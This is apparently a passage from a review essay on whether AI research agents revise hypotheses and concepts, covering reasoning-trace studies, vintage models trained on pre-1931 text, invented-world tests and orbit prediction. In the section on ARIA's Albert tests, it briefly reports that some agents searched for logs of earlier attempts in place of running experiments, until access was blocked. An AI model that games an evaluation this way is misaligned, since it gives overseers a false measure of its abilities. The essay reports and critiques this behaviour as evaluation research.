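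The study covered three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B), each run with two scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text, while in the other it sends the requests in a separate structured format. The best agents scored nearly perfectly on the easier procedures, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and molecule tasks. In those two domains, the chance that four runs in a row would succeed was below 10%.

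An agent can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers also looked at the reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in 626 traces, which are records of ReAct runs, as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement or a commitment to an answer. The model then linked related steps, such as a test and the evidence it produced, or evidence and a hypothesis it contradicted. This turns each trace into a graph in which different kinds of reasoning form recognisable patterns. If evidence against a hypothesis links to a revised hypothesis, the agent revised its hypothesis because of the evidence. If a piece of evidence links to no later step, the agent ignored it.

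Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and never updated a belief in 71%. They revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in only 26%. In 53% they stated a hypothesis and never tested it, and they tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule and guessed that it was a certain isopropyl ester. It simulated that ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, arguing that simulations can have errors.

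### How to read the 68%

The three models differed a good deal. The table gives the percentage of each model's traces that contain a pattern at least once.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects a result and never uses it | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Never revises a hypothesis | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revises a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Leaves a contradiction unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
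| Tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 13 | 2 | 6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and revised its hypotheses most often, but it also ignored evidence most often, probably because it used its tools more and so had more results to leave unused. A single unused result is enough to count a trace in the 68%, so that figure is a poor measure of stubbornness. It would also be easier to interpret alongside a figure for chemists, who make many measurements they never use.

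The 71% figure has a similar problem, because an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise, and an agent following a known procedure may have no real hypothesis. A better measure is how often an agent met a contradiction and left it unresolved, which happened in roughly a quarter of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. That is still high for a scientist, but much lower than 68%.

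The labelling may also exaggerate the problem. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels, so the labels it assigned were mostly sound. But an agent counts as ignoring evidence when a link is missing, and the labelling model was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of. An agent that used a result without saying so in writing would therefore appear to have ignored it.

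Ríos-García and colleagues also asked whether the model or the scaffold matters more. They wrote test questions for each domain, some about facts and some about reasoning, and estimated each model's ability from its answers with a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. They then used these abilities, the task and the scaffold to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning, and that developers will have to train models on the reasoning itself.

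The 1.5% is weak support for that conclusion, because how much of the variance a factor explains depends on how much the factor varied. The models ranged from GPT-4o to one released a year later, while the two scaffolds were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the model calls tools. Neither had a planner, a second agent to criticise the first, or organised memory. The comparison shows that this difference between scaffolds hardly matters, but it doesn't show what a very different scaffold could do.

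In a more informative experiment, they started agents partway through a task, with the first steps of an earlier successful run already in the conversation. In one of the simple workflows, one or two of these steps were enough to raise the success rate. When the agent had to identify ions or molecules or plan a synthesis, the steps helped only if they covered nearly the whole solution.

### A gene that did not do what the textbook says

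A system may also miss an anomaly because it has already learned the accepted answer. In *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, Ding and Li (2025) gave GPT-4 a simplified version of the research that won François Jacob and Jacques Monod a Nobel Prize in 1965. GPT-4 had to find out how three genes, P, I and O, control whether the bacterium *E. coli* makes an enzyme that breaks down lactose. The model designed experiments, and one of the researchers ran them in a simulated laboratory and reported the results.

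In the simulation, the I gene sends out a chemical that makes the O gene physically block production of the enzyme. Lactose lifts the block by binding to the chemical. The P gene does nothing. In textbooks, however, P is the promoter, which the cell needs to start making the enzyme, so a well-read biologist or a language model would wrongly expect the simulated P gene to be necessary too.

GPT-4 identified the textbook system and proposed five hypotheses at once, including that P is a promoter. It then designed all 12 experiments in a single batch. The results did not support its claim about P, but GPT-4 neither changed the hypothesis nor requested another experiment. It concluded that its findings agreed with the textbook model.

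It also missed the experiments that distinguish a chemical effect from a physical one. These use cells with two copies of each gene, on different chromosomes. A chemical from a working I gene can reach the O gene on either chromosome, whereas a working O gene blocks only the enzyme genes beside it. In an earlier study of the same task by Takeshi Okada and Herbert Simon, 78% of people ran the relevant experiment for I and 56% ran the one for O. They ran experiments one at a time and considered 14 hypotheses on average.

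GPT-4's final explanation scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the people averaged 1.67. Ding and Li conclude that current generative AI can make only incremental discoveries because it lacks curiosity and imagination. Two runs of a single model in April 2024 cannot support such a broad conclusion, and the people did not do very well either. Prior knowledge might explain why GPT-4 and the people differed over P better than imagination does. Someone who has learned that P is a promoter has more reason to distrust a result that points the other way than someone who has not. A fairer comparison would use biologists who know the textbook account.

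Still, the case is relevant to concept revision because the model failed where its prior knowledge was strongest. Revising a concept usually requires setting aside something that nearly every text in the field takes for granted. GPT-4 did not do this even for one gene in a simulation, where the correct answer was that P has no effect and required no new concept.

### Requiring an agent to record its beliefs

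In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) tried to repair this kind of failure with a scaffold called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which records every hypothesis an agent proposes and the probability the agent gives it. The agent may change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and certifying that the evidence is sound. It may call a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8 and refuted once it falls to 0.2. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further, refine one into a new version, or merge several.

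They tested the protocol on questions about crystals. In one task, the agent had to find out which of seven crystal structures a simulator predicts for each compound in a family of dioxides, and explain the pattern. No model could have memorised the answer, because nobody knows how that simulator behaves until someone runs it. For comparison, they gave the same task and base model, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, to an ordinary planning agent, which makes a plan, carries it out and plans again. Each agent had three runs.

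The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a belief. With the protocol, 78% of the transitions from a piece of evidence led straight to an update. Updates could also go against the agent's expectations. In another task, about how metal atoms arrange themselves in a more complicated family of compounds, the agent proposed a standard electronic explanation with a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 based on the evidence. It refined the explanation, gave the new version a probability of 0.58, and lowered that to 0.18. It then looked for a different explanation.

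Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers counted updates. When the agent with the protocol attached evidence that moved a probability, that automatically counted as an update. The planning agent had no such tool, so GPT-5.5 had to look for updates in the agent's free text. The zero means that the planning agent never wrote down a changed belief, though it may have changed course without saying why. The comparison also concerns how the agents worked and does not establish that the protocol led to better explanations.

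Another weakness is that the agent chooses the probabilities itself. In one example, it lowered the probability of a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single result, which cut the odds from 0.54 to 0.19. Under Bayes' rule, this means the agent treated the result as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true, but nobody checked whether that ratio was reasonable.

Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent never overturned a hypothesis to which it had initially assigned a probability above 0.7. Either it was confident only when it should have been, or it did not test these hypotheses hard enough. Merged hypotheses started at an average of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. The agent also checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, which is better evidence than the probabilities.

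The same model behaved very differently with the protocol, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim that scaffolds cannot help. But the model mattered too. On the dioxide task, GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4.0. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. Apparently, a scaffold can make a capable model keep track of its beliefs, but a weaker model leaves much of the scaffold unused.

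The protocol lets an agent refute, refine or merge hypotheses, but each hypothesis must belong to a fixed research question and include a prediction the agent can test. The register has no entries for the terms themselves. If an agent found that "prefers a structure" means two different things for two kinds of compound, it could put this into a hypothesis, but no step in the protocol would prompt it to look. All three final rules were level 1 claims, stated in terms chemists already use, such as charge, size and covalency. Developers could add a step in which the agent checks, after several refutations, whether the hypotheses share a faulty term, though a model might not use this step well.

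### Whether models propose that something is absent

An agent could handle every result correctly and still never consider an unusual idea. Revising a concept often involves denying something everyone expects. Lavoisier denied that a burning substance gives off phlogiston, and Einstein denied that all observers share one time. An agent that seldom proposes that something expected is absent would therefore miss some of the most important revisions.

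In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such proposals on a large scale. They invited scientists who had together written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in their own papers. The 6,749 who took part rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it.

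Every model proposed substantive null hypotheses, which state that an expected effect does not exist, far less often than the human authors, who also rarely proposed them. Bao and colleagues think the models amplify a pattern they learned from the literature, because journals publish few null results. They add that a useful null hypothesis is harder to write than a positive one. "Coffee has no effect on the colour of the sky" is true but worthless, because a null hypothesis is interesting only when people have a good reason to expect the effect. To propose a useful one, a model has to know what a field expects as well as what it has found.

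The comparison is somewhat uneven because the authors knew their fields from experience and often had early results. Some may have proposed a null hypothesis because they had already looked for the effect and not found it. The gap remained when the models received more information or could search the web, but neither gave them access to researchers' unpublished failures. The models also worked in a single round, without the repeated criticism that systems such as Co-Scientist use.

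Bao and colleagues conclude that "contesting the categories themselves" remains a task for human scientists, which goes further than their survey does. Their evidence concerns null hypotheses, and someone can propose that an effect is absent without contesting any category. A shortage of null hypotheses makes it less likely that models often question a field's categories, but the researchers did not count how often models do this.

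### How similar the models' ideas are

In their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment, Bisht and colleagues tested whether one model might find an unusual idea that another misses. They gave twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 recent papers, 50 on AI for materials and 52 on biology, and asked for a new hypothesis extending each one. Every model answered ten times per paper.

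They compared the answers by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how closely the lists point in the same direction. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated. On the materials papers, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and two from different companies' models averaged 0.64. For biology the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Answers about different papers were much less alike, at 0.39 and 0.30.

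They also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of answers contains, using a measure called the Vendi score. One puts the similarities in a table, divides by the number of answers, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which describe how the variety spreads over independent directions. The score is

exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 1 if the answers are identical, 2 if they are unrelated, and about 1.6 if their similarity is 0.64. Taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of one model raised the score from 2.9 to 3.6 for materials and from 2.6 to 3.1 for biology, a gain of less than one distinct idea in each field.

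This is good evidence that the models resemble each other, but there was no human comparison group. Ten biologists who had just read the same paper might also suggest similar next steps. Bao and colleagues compared models with people and got a more favourable result. Models without a separate reasoning stage converged on similar hypotheses, but the reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as those of the human authors. The two findings are compatible, since people and models may be equally repetitive when they start from the same puzzle. They weaken the idea that models inevitably produce a narrower range of hypotheses than scientists do.

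The experiment also does not identify the cause. Bisht and colleagues suspect preference training, but all twelve models were trained on largely the same literature, which could have the same effect.

Both groups measured diversity by similarity of meaning, which has the same weakness as the AI Scientist's novelty filter. This measure may count a hypothesis that redefines an old term as a near duplicate, while a hypothesis about an unfamiliar material will look distinctive even if it only applies a standard idea.

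### Who picks out the unusual idea

If a model proposes an unusual idea, the idea still has to be chosen from among many more ordinary ones, and in many research systems another model makes this choice. Bao and colleagues found that such judges are unreliable. Given two hypotheses, a judge had to pick the one that experts had rated higher, so guessing would be right half the time. On novelty, one of OpenAI's research agents, running on the o4-mini model, was right 43% of the time, and the best of the general scoring models they tried was right 49% of the time. Model judges also gave most hypotheses fairly good marks and rated models' hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' hypotheses. Encouraging them to use extreme scores hardly changed this.

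The researchers then trained their own judge on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it was right about novelty 69% of the time. By comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. So a model can learn what scientists currently like, but that may not help with unusual ideas. The scientists in the survey preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, and a judge that had learned this preference would probably have marked down Shechtman's crystals. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists change their standards as a field develops, and that a model trained on today's ratings learns only today's standards.

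Scientists' preferences may also explain why AI could narrow science even when the models' suggestions are varied. The analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, which linked AI use to a smaller range of topics, also found 22% less engagement between scientists, according to Bisht and colleagues. Scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. Scientists who want to be cited therefore have a reason to choose topics with plenty of data, where AI helps most, and if many do so, the field narrows. Bao and colleagues similarly propose that scientists take only the probable suggestions from a varied list.

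They also looked for signs of this in 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts containing a null statement had been rising, perhaps because of reforms that encourage scientists to report failures, but it fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing is consistent with their survey but does not establish that AI was the cause. They ruled out the simple explanation that language models remove null statements when polishing text, because the proportion stayed the same when a model polished 100,000 older abstracts.

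*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by contrast, links AI-related research to higher creativity across more than a million publications, particularly where researchers adapted AI to the needs of their research. This need not contradict the narrowing, because each paper can be more creative while the papers together cover fewer topics. Like the analysis by Hao and colleagues, it concerns scientists who use AI rather than agents that choose their own hypotheses.

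The number of topics a field covers is also a poor guide to conceptual change. A field could change its central concept without covering more topics, or cover many new topics using decades-old concepts.

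## Tests in which the concept to be found is withheld

Current training text contains many explanations of relativity, so a language model that explains relativity may just be recalling them. The same is true of almost any concept a tester could ask for. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training models only on old text, putting agents in invented worlds with unfamiliar laws, and disguising real discoveries or simulating the data behind them.

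### Stopping the training text at 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed testing whether a language model trained on what people knew up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity. Drawing on a report in Nature, the journalist 张 (2026) writes in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Hassabis sees this as a way to test for general AI.

The cutoff year affects what the test could show. Einstein described the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A complete library up to 1911 would therefore include the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model cannot reach by itself. A model given that library would still have to replace the concept of gravity as a force with the curvature of space and time, which is at least a level 3 change. But testing whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle would require text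 that stops before 1907.

Five researchers have worked out a similar proposal, the Einstein Test, in more detail. After developers submit their system, a committee picks a historical breakthrough and supplies everything people knew before it. A separate testing team describes the problems that scientists of the time could not solve. Human experts act as research assistants, so if the system asks for an experiment that was feasible at the time, they supply the result. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

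The description of the unsolved problems could easily give away the answer. The proposal warns about this, but one of its own examples does it. For special relativity, the system might have to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, though hardly anyone before 1905 thought that moving clocks really ran slow. The pass mark is also too generous for a test of concepts, because a system could give a formally equivalent answer and still treat a moving observer's time as fictitious, as Poincaré did.

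### A near miss on light

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something like this on a small scale. He trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on text from before 1900. He wanted to see whether it could produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to 张, he gave the model descriptions of physical phenomena, including the photoelectric effect, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

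In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons but does not give each one more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets, so that an electron leaves with at most

E = hν − W

where hν is the energy of one packet of light with frequency ν, and W is the energy it takes to free the electron. Machina Mirabilis once answered that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses, which is close to half of Einstein's idea. The other half is the link between a packet's energy and its frequency, and physicists needed that link to predict anything new.

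The model may not have invented even the first half. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes described X-rays as a long succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. A model trained on text from before 1900 could have learned the phrase from his description. Applying it to ordinary light would still be a new claim, but at level 1.

Hla's prompts also contained part of the answer. Philipp Lenard showed only in 1902 that brightness does not affect the electrons' energy, so a model with a 1900 cutoff could learn this only from the prompt. The lift prompt revealed more, because it contained most of the equivalence principle. Even with this help, the model usually failed. It produced plausible sentences in the style of the period but did not connect the phenomena correctly.

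### Later facts in old text

Talkie, the largest of the early vintage models, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They suggest testing vintage models on later inventions and ideas, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Turing's paper would be a good test of concepts because it gave an exact meaning to the vague idea of a calculation that someone can carry out by following rules.

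But talkie's training data includes some text written after its cutoff date, in misdated modern documents and in modern introductions or footnotes to old books. The model can therefore produce some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier, smaller version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. The developers filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but the filter missed some. They also can't find out what the model was trained on by asking it. Landymore, in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, quotes Duvenaud as writing that the models are not yet smart enough to work out their own cutoff date.

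Modern ideas can also enter a model after its main training. The developers turned talkie into a conversation partner using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but they then had one of Anthropic's Claude models rate its answers and trained it on chats with another. After this kind of training, the smaller version started to write in lists, like a modern website. A judge model trained on texts about relativity could reward answers that lean towards relativity, without anyone intending it.

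Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with their model, TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the scanned text. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they allowed only answers whose words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They then measured how much later events surprised the model. If a model gives a description n bytes long the probability p, its surprise in bits per byte is

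−log₂(p) / n

A higher number means that the model assigns the description a lower probability. For vintage models, the number rises for events after their cutoffs, while for a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, it stays fairly flat. This is good evidence that most later history is missing from the vintage models. It can't rule out a leak of one particular concept, because the result averages over many events and a single footnote about curved space could spoil a test.

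As a simple control, testers could ask for the new theory without first describing the puzzle that led to it. If a model's answer includes curved space when the prompt includes nothing odd about gravity, the idea was probably in its training data.

### Why failure by a small model says little

Luo and colleagues also gave several models three multiple-choice tests. Two consist of school science questions, and in the third, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. A model guessing at random would get about 25% right.

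| Model | Latest text | Parameters (billions) | Easier science (%) | Harder science (%) | Continuations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis (listed as GPT-1900) | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

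Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder science questions. A model this weak would probably fail at relativity even if language models can form concepts, so its failure is not evidence that they can't. Even talkie is only slightly ahead of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. Comparing the two is a little unfair to talkie, since some questions involve things that nobody knew in its time. Removing these questions roughly halved the gap between the two models.

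Size is only part of the problem, since Qwen3-4B is about as large as Hla's model and performs far better. Old text is scarce, and software often misreads scans of it. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same works transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software reads scans more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the test.

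Scientific papers may matter most for these tests, but they are the scarcest training text. The Royal Society's papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, while books from Harvard's library make up 97.7%. Both talkie and TypewriterLM were also trained mainly or only on English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in German. A model could therefore fail to find relativity because its training text lacked the relevant physics.

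For now, modern models score best on knowledge of the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), two versions of talkie scored 20.3 and 22.6 on a set of questions about earlier periods, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Testers therefore have to choose between a weak model that probably lacks the concept and a strong one that certainly has it.

Failures should be more informative when the vintage models are larger. Levine and colleagues planned a GPT-3-level one for the summer of 2026, and they estimate that enough old text exists to train one like the original ChatGPT. Even that would be much weaker than the models that now solve open problems in mathematics. A success by a vintage model of any size would be striking, as long as the testers could rule out a leak.

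### Invented worlds with hidden rules

Testers who invent a world can use the newest models, because the world's laws appear in no training text. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, did this in June 2026. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes an AI scientist called Albert, which explores simulated worlds with simulated instruments. Several agents share the work:

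1. The Explorer uses the instruments to take some first measurements.
2. The Theorist reads the notes and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with experiments to test them.
3. The Director picks the most useful hypothesis to test next, or decides that the theory is complete.
4. The Technician carries out the experiment.
5. If the notes grow too long, the Chronicler condenses them.

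The system repeats every step except the first until the Director submits a theory, for up to 24 hours. The five worlds are based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules that differ completely from those on Earth.

| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
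| Chemistry | All five | Two |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most three in each | At most three in each |

If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. No model that ARIA tried found certain rules in the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. ARIA reports that scores rose substantially over the six months before the test, and developers have released stronger models since.

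These results are impressive if one expected models only to repeat rules they had read, but the scoring overstates how well the models did. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. An agent with an independent 50% chance of finding each of five rules would find 2.5 on average, but its best of three runs would average about 3.4. ARIA also took no points off for wrong rules, so an agent could improve its score by submitting many guesses. An agent that submitted five true rules and fifteen false ones would score as well as one that submitted only the five true rules, though it would not have understood the world very well.

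In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA blocked access to them. ARIA sensibly keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, and the published account gives no scores for people in the same worlds. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how hard the rules are or what kind of thinking they require.

Whether finding a hidden rule requires a new concept depends on the rule. Suppose that in the chemistry world a blue liquid freezes when heated. This is strange, but an agent can state it with the words "liquid", "freeze" and "heat", so it is a level 1 claim. Finding it requires belief revision, because the agent has to trust its measurements over what it has read about Earth, which GPT-4 failed to do with the simulated P gene.

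Other rules would require a level 2 concept. For example, each substance could have a hidden number, and two substances could react only if their numbers add up to more than ten. An agent could list which pairs react, but to predict new pairs it would have to assign the numbers itself, much as BACON assigned conductances to wires. It is unclear from the public description whether any of ARIA's rules are like this. ARIA leaves open whether models can invent new categories and has asked for ideas for experiments that could answer this question.

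### Discoveries without their vocabulary

Testers can also hide a known discovery by removing its name and technical terms. *AInstein*, a workshop summary of a project by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, describes turning landmark discoveries into puzzles this way. The approach needs few resources and works with any model, but a model may still recognise the discovery. For example, a puzzle about messengers who always travel at the same speed, however fast the sender is moving, is recognisably about light.

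*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) avoids famous discoveries by using 1,214 papers from the ICLR 2025 machine learning conference. These papers were too recent for the models to have learned from. One model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem, leaving out the solution. Another proposed a solution without searching the literature, then revised it in response to its own criticism and that of a second model. A language model then judged whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matched the published method.

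The models succeeded on more than 70% of the problems but, by a strict standard, rediscovered the published solution less than 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were solving the problems rather than recalling the answers. They also found that the models did well with familiar methods but failed when a solution required applying an idea from another field, as Darwin did when he extended Malthus's argument about human population to all living things.

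Twenty AI researchers compared some of the models' proposals with published ones, without knowing which were which. The problems came from the following year's conference. Excluding ties, the researchers judged the models' proposals more likely to solve the problem 73.5% of the time and more original 65.2% of the time.

However, nobody ran the proposed methods, and a fluent plan may look better than a real method with its compromises. The experts, like those in Gupta and Pruthi's study, also could not recognise every borrowed idea. A low rate of rediscovery is hard to interpret because most machine learning problems have many reasonable solutions. A different answer could be an independent discovery or a standard technique that the original researchers had good reason not to use.

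The problem statement is a more serious limit on what the test can show about concept revision. It comes from the abstract of a finished paper, so it reflects decisions already made about what was wrong with earlier methods and what would count as an improvement. A model can propose a new method within that framing, and may define a useful new quantity in doing so, but the test does not allow for an answer that rejects the problem.

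### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Testers can withhold a concept from the start by training a model only on numbers from a simulation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws. They then trained a network of the type used in language models, with 109 million parameters, to predict where each planet would go next. The network received only positions and the time between them. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) above 0.9999.

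Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, by treating them as ellipses, but Newton's concept of force applied to many other things. To find out whether the network had a similar concept, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further, on a limited number of examples, to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. If the network already represented the planets' masses and distances, it should have learned this easily. They then used PySR, the program for finding equations, to find the formula that best described its answers.

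The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The network's answers implied a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When a simple comparison model received the masses, velocities and relative positions directly, its answers implied the right law every time, so the task was possible.

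Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned local tricks instead of one general law. Mullainathan, one of the four researchers, regards the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as a real conceptual advance but, 张 reports, does not think models can yet infer general laws from sparse data.

The failure turned out to depend on the network's setup. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated code. The network had to learn which bins were adjacent and never did so precisely, so it could hardly have worked out distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

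They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the result was reversed, and it encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999. One can see why from the standard approximation for a planet's next position:

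r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the bend due to gravity. In it, a is the acceleration towards the Sun, of size GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and r is the planet's distance from the Sun. In the simulation GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, so at a distance of 1 the bend is 0.04. A network that is given only two positions has little data for fitting an ellipse, and its easiest way to predict well is to compute the pull of gravity.

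So a general-purpose network can form an internal quantity that corresponds to force, a level 2 concept, without anyone supplying it. This supports the search view. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they found the force inside the network by looking for it. They acknowledge that a fully autonomous system would need a way to find and state such quantities without being told what they are.

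The network also predicted better when it was given more positions and fitted ellipses. A developer who judged it only by its predictions would have chosen Kepler's concepts over Newton's. The concept of force is useful for explaining other phenomena, such as tides and falling apples, which were not in the data.

Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version of their test on three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models can state Newton's law of gravitation, so they had the concept but failed to recognise that it applied. Failure on a test that withholds a concept may likewise mean that the model didn't recognise what kind of question it was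 facing.

### What a test of redefinition would need

The table gives the highest level of change that each test could reveal, which is often higher than anything the models achieved.

| Test | What it withholds | What people supply | Highest level it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage models | Everything written after a certain date | The old text and a description of the puzzle | 4, if testers judge the meaning of an answer as well as its formulas |
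| Albert | The laws of an invented world | The instruments and their readings | 1, or 2 if some rules depend on a hidden quantity |
| AInstein | The published method | The problem | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Orbit prediction | Force and mass | Positions, and the concept to look for | 2 |

Vintage models are the only ones in the table that begin with an established human concept that later needed changing. Level 3 requires this, because a system can't redefine a term it does not have. The test must also distinguish a redefinition from a patch. When an experiment in 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, Lorentz kept the ether and, as Djajadikerta recounts, proposed that objects shorten as they move through it. Einstein's theory accounts for the same result without an ether, so a test that accepts any explanation that fits the data would pass both.

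Testers could instead look at how the model uses the term afterwards, much as Vafa and colleagues looked at how their network handled a new task. For example, special relativity predicts that an unstable particle that lasts 2.2 microseconds on average at rest will last about 22 microseconds when moving at 99.5% of the speed of light. A model has reason to apply Lorentz's local time to this particle only if it has accepted local time as time, rather than as an aid to calculating with light waves. Correct answers for several quite different kinds of clock would be good evidence that the model's concept of time had changed.

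An invented world could test the same ability in today's strongest models. Suppose the agent gets an instrument that measures a quantity called strength, and a handbook of laws about materials, many of them stated in terms of strength. The instrument's reading is the sum of two properties, one that determines how a material bends and one that determines how it burns. In the handbook's materials the two properties always rise and fall together, so the laws work. The agent then receives new materials in which the two properties vary separately. It can keep "strength" and list the exceptions, or it can split the term in two, much as Joseph Black separated the amount of heat in a body from its temperature. A list of exceptions won't help the agent predict how the next material behaves, so testers could score its predictions without interpreting its wording.

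One group of agents should make predictions without any hint that "strength" might be a bad term, because noticing this is the hardest part of the task. A second group could receive the hint. If only the second group succeeded, that would show that models can repair a concept but can't notice that it needs repair.

There should also be a matching world where the instrument is faulty and "strength" is a sound concept. An agent that redefines its terms whenever a reading looks odd would do well in the first world but badly in this one. Wrong claims should lower the score, and every run should count. People should attempt the same worlds, since nobody knows how often a good scientist would split the term. People should probably also build the worlds without a model's help, because ARIA worries that worlds designed with one may suit models too well.

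## New definitions and constructions in AI mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid the main weakness of vintage models. A model can't recall a proof that nobody has found, so testers can use the strongest models without hiding anything from them. Since May 2026, AI systems have settled many famous problems, and at least one of the proofs contains an object that a specialist had never seen. Mathematics therefore provides the strongest evidence that AI systems create something conceptual, although so far they have mostly created constructions rather than theories.

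### Problems, constructions and theories

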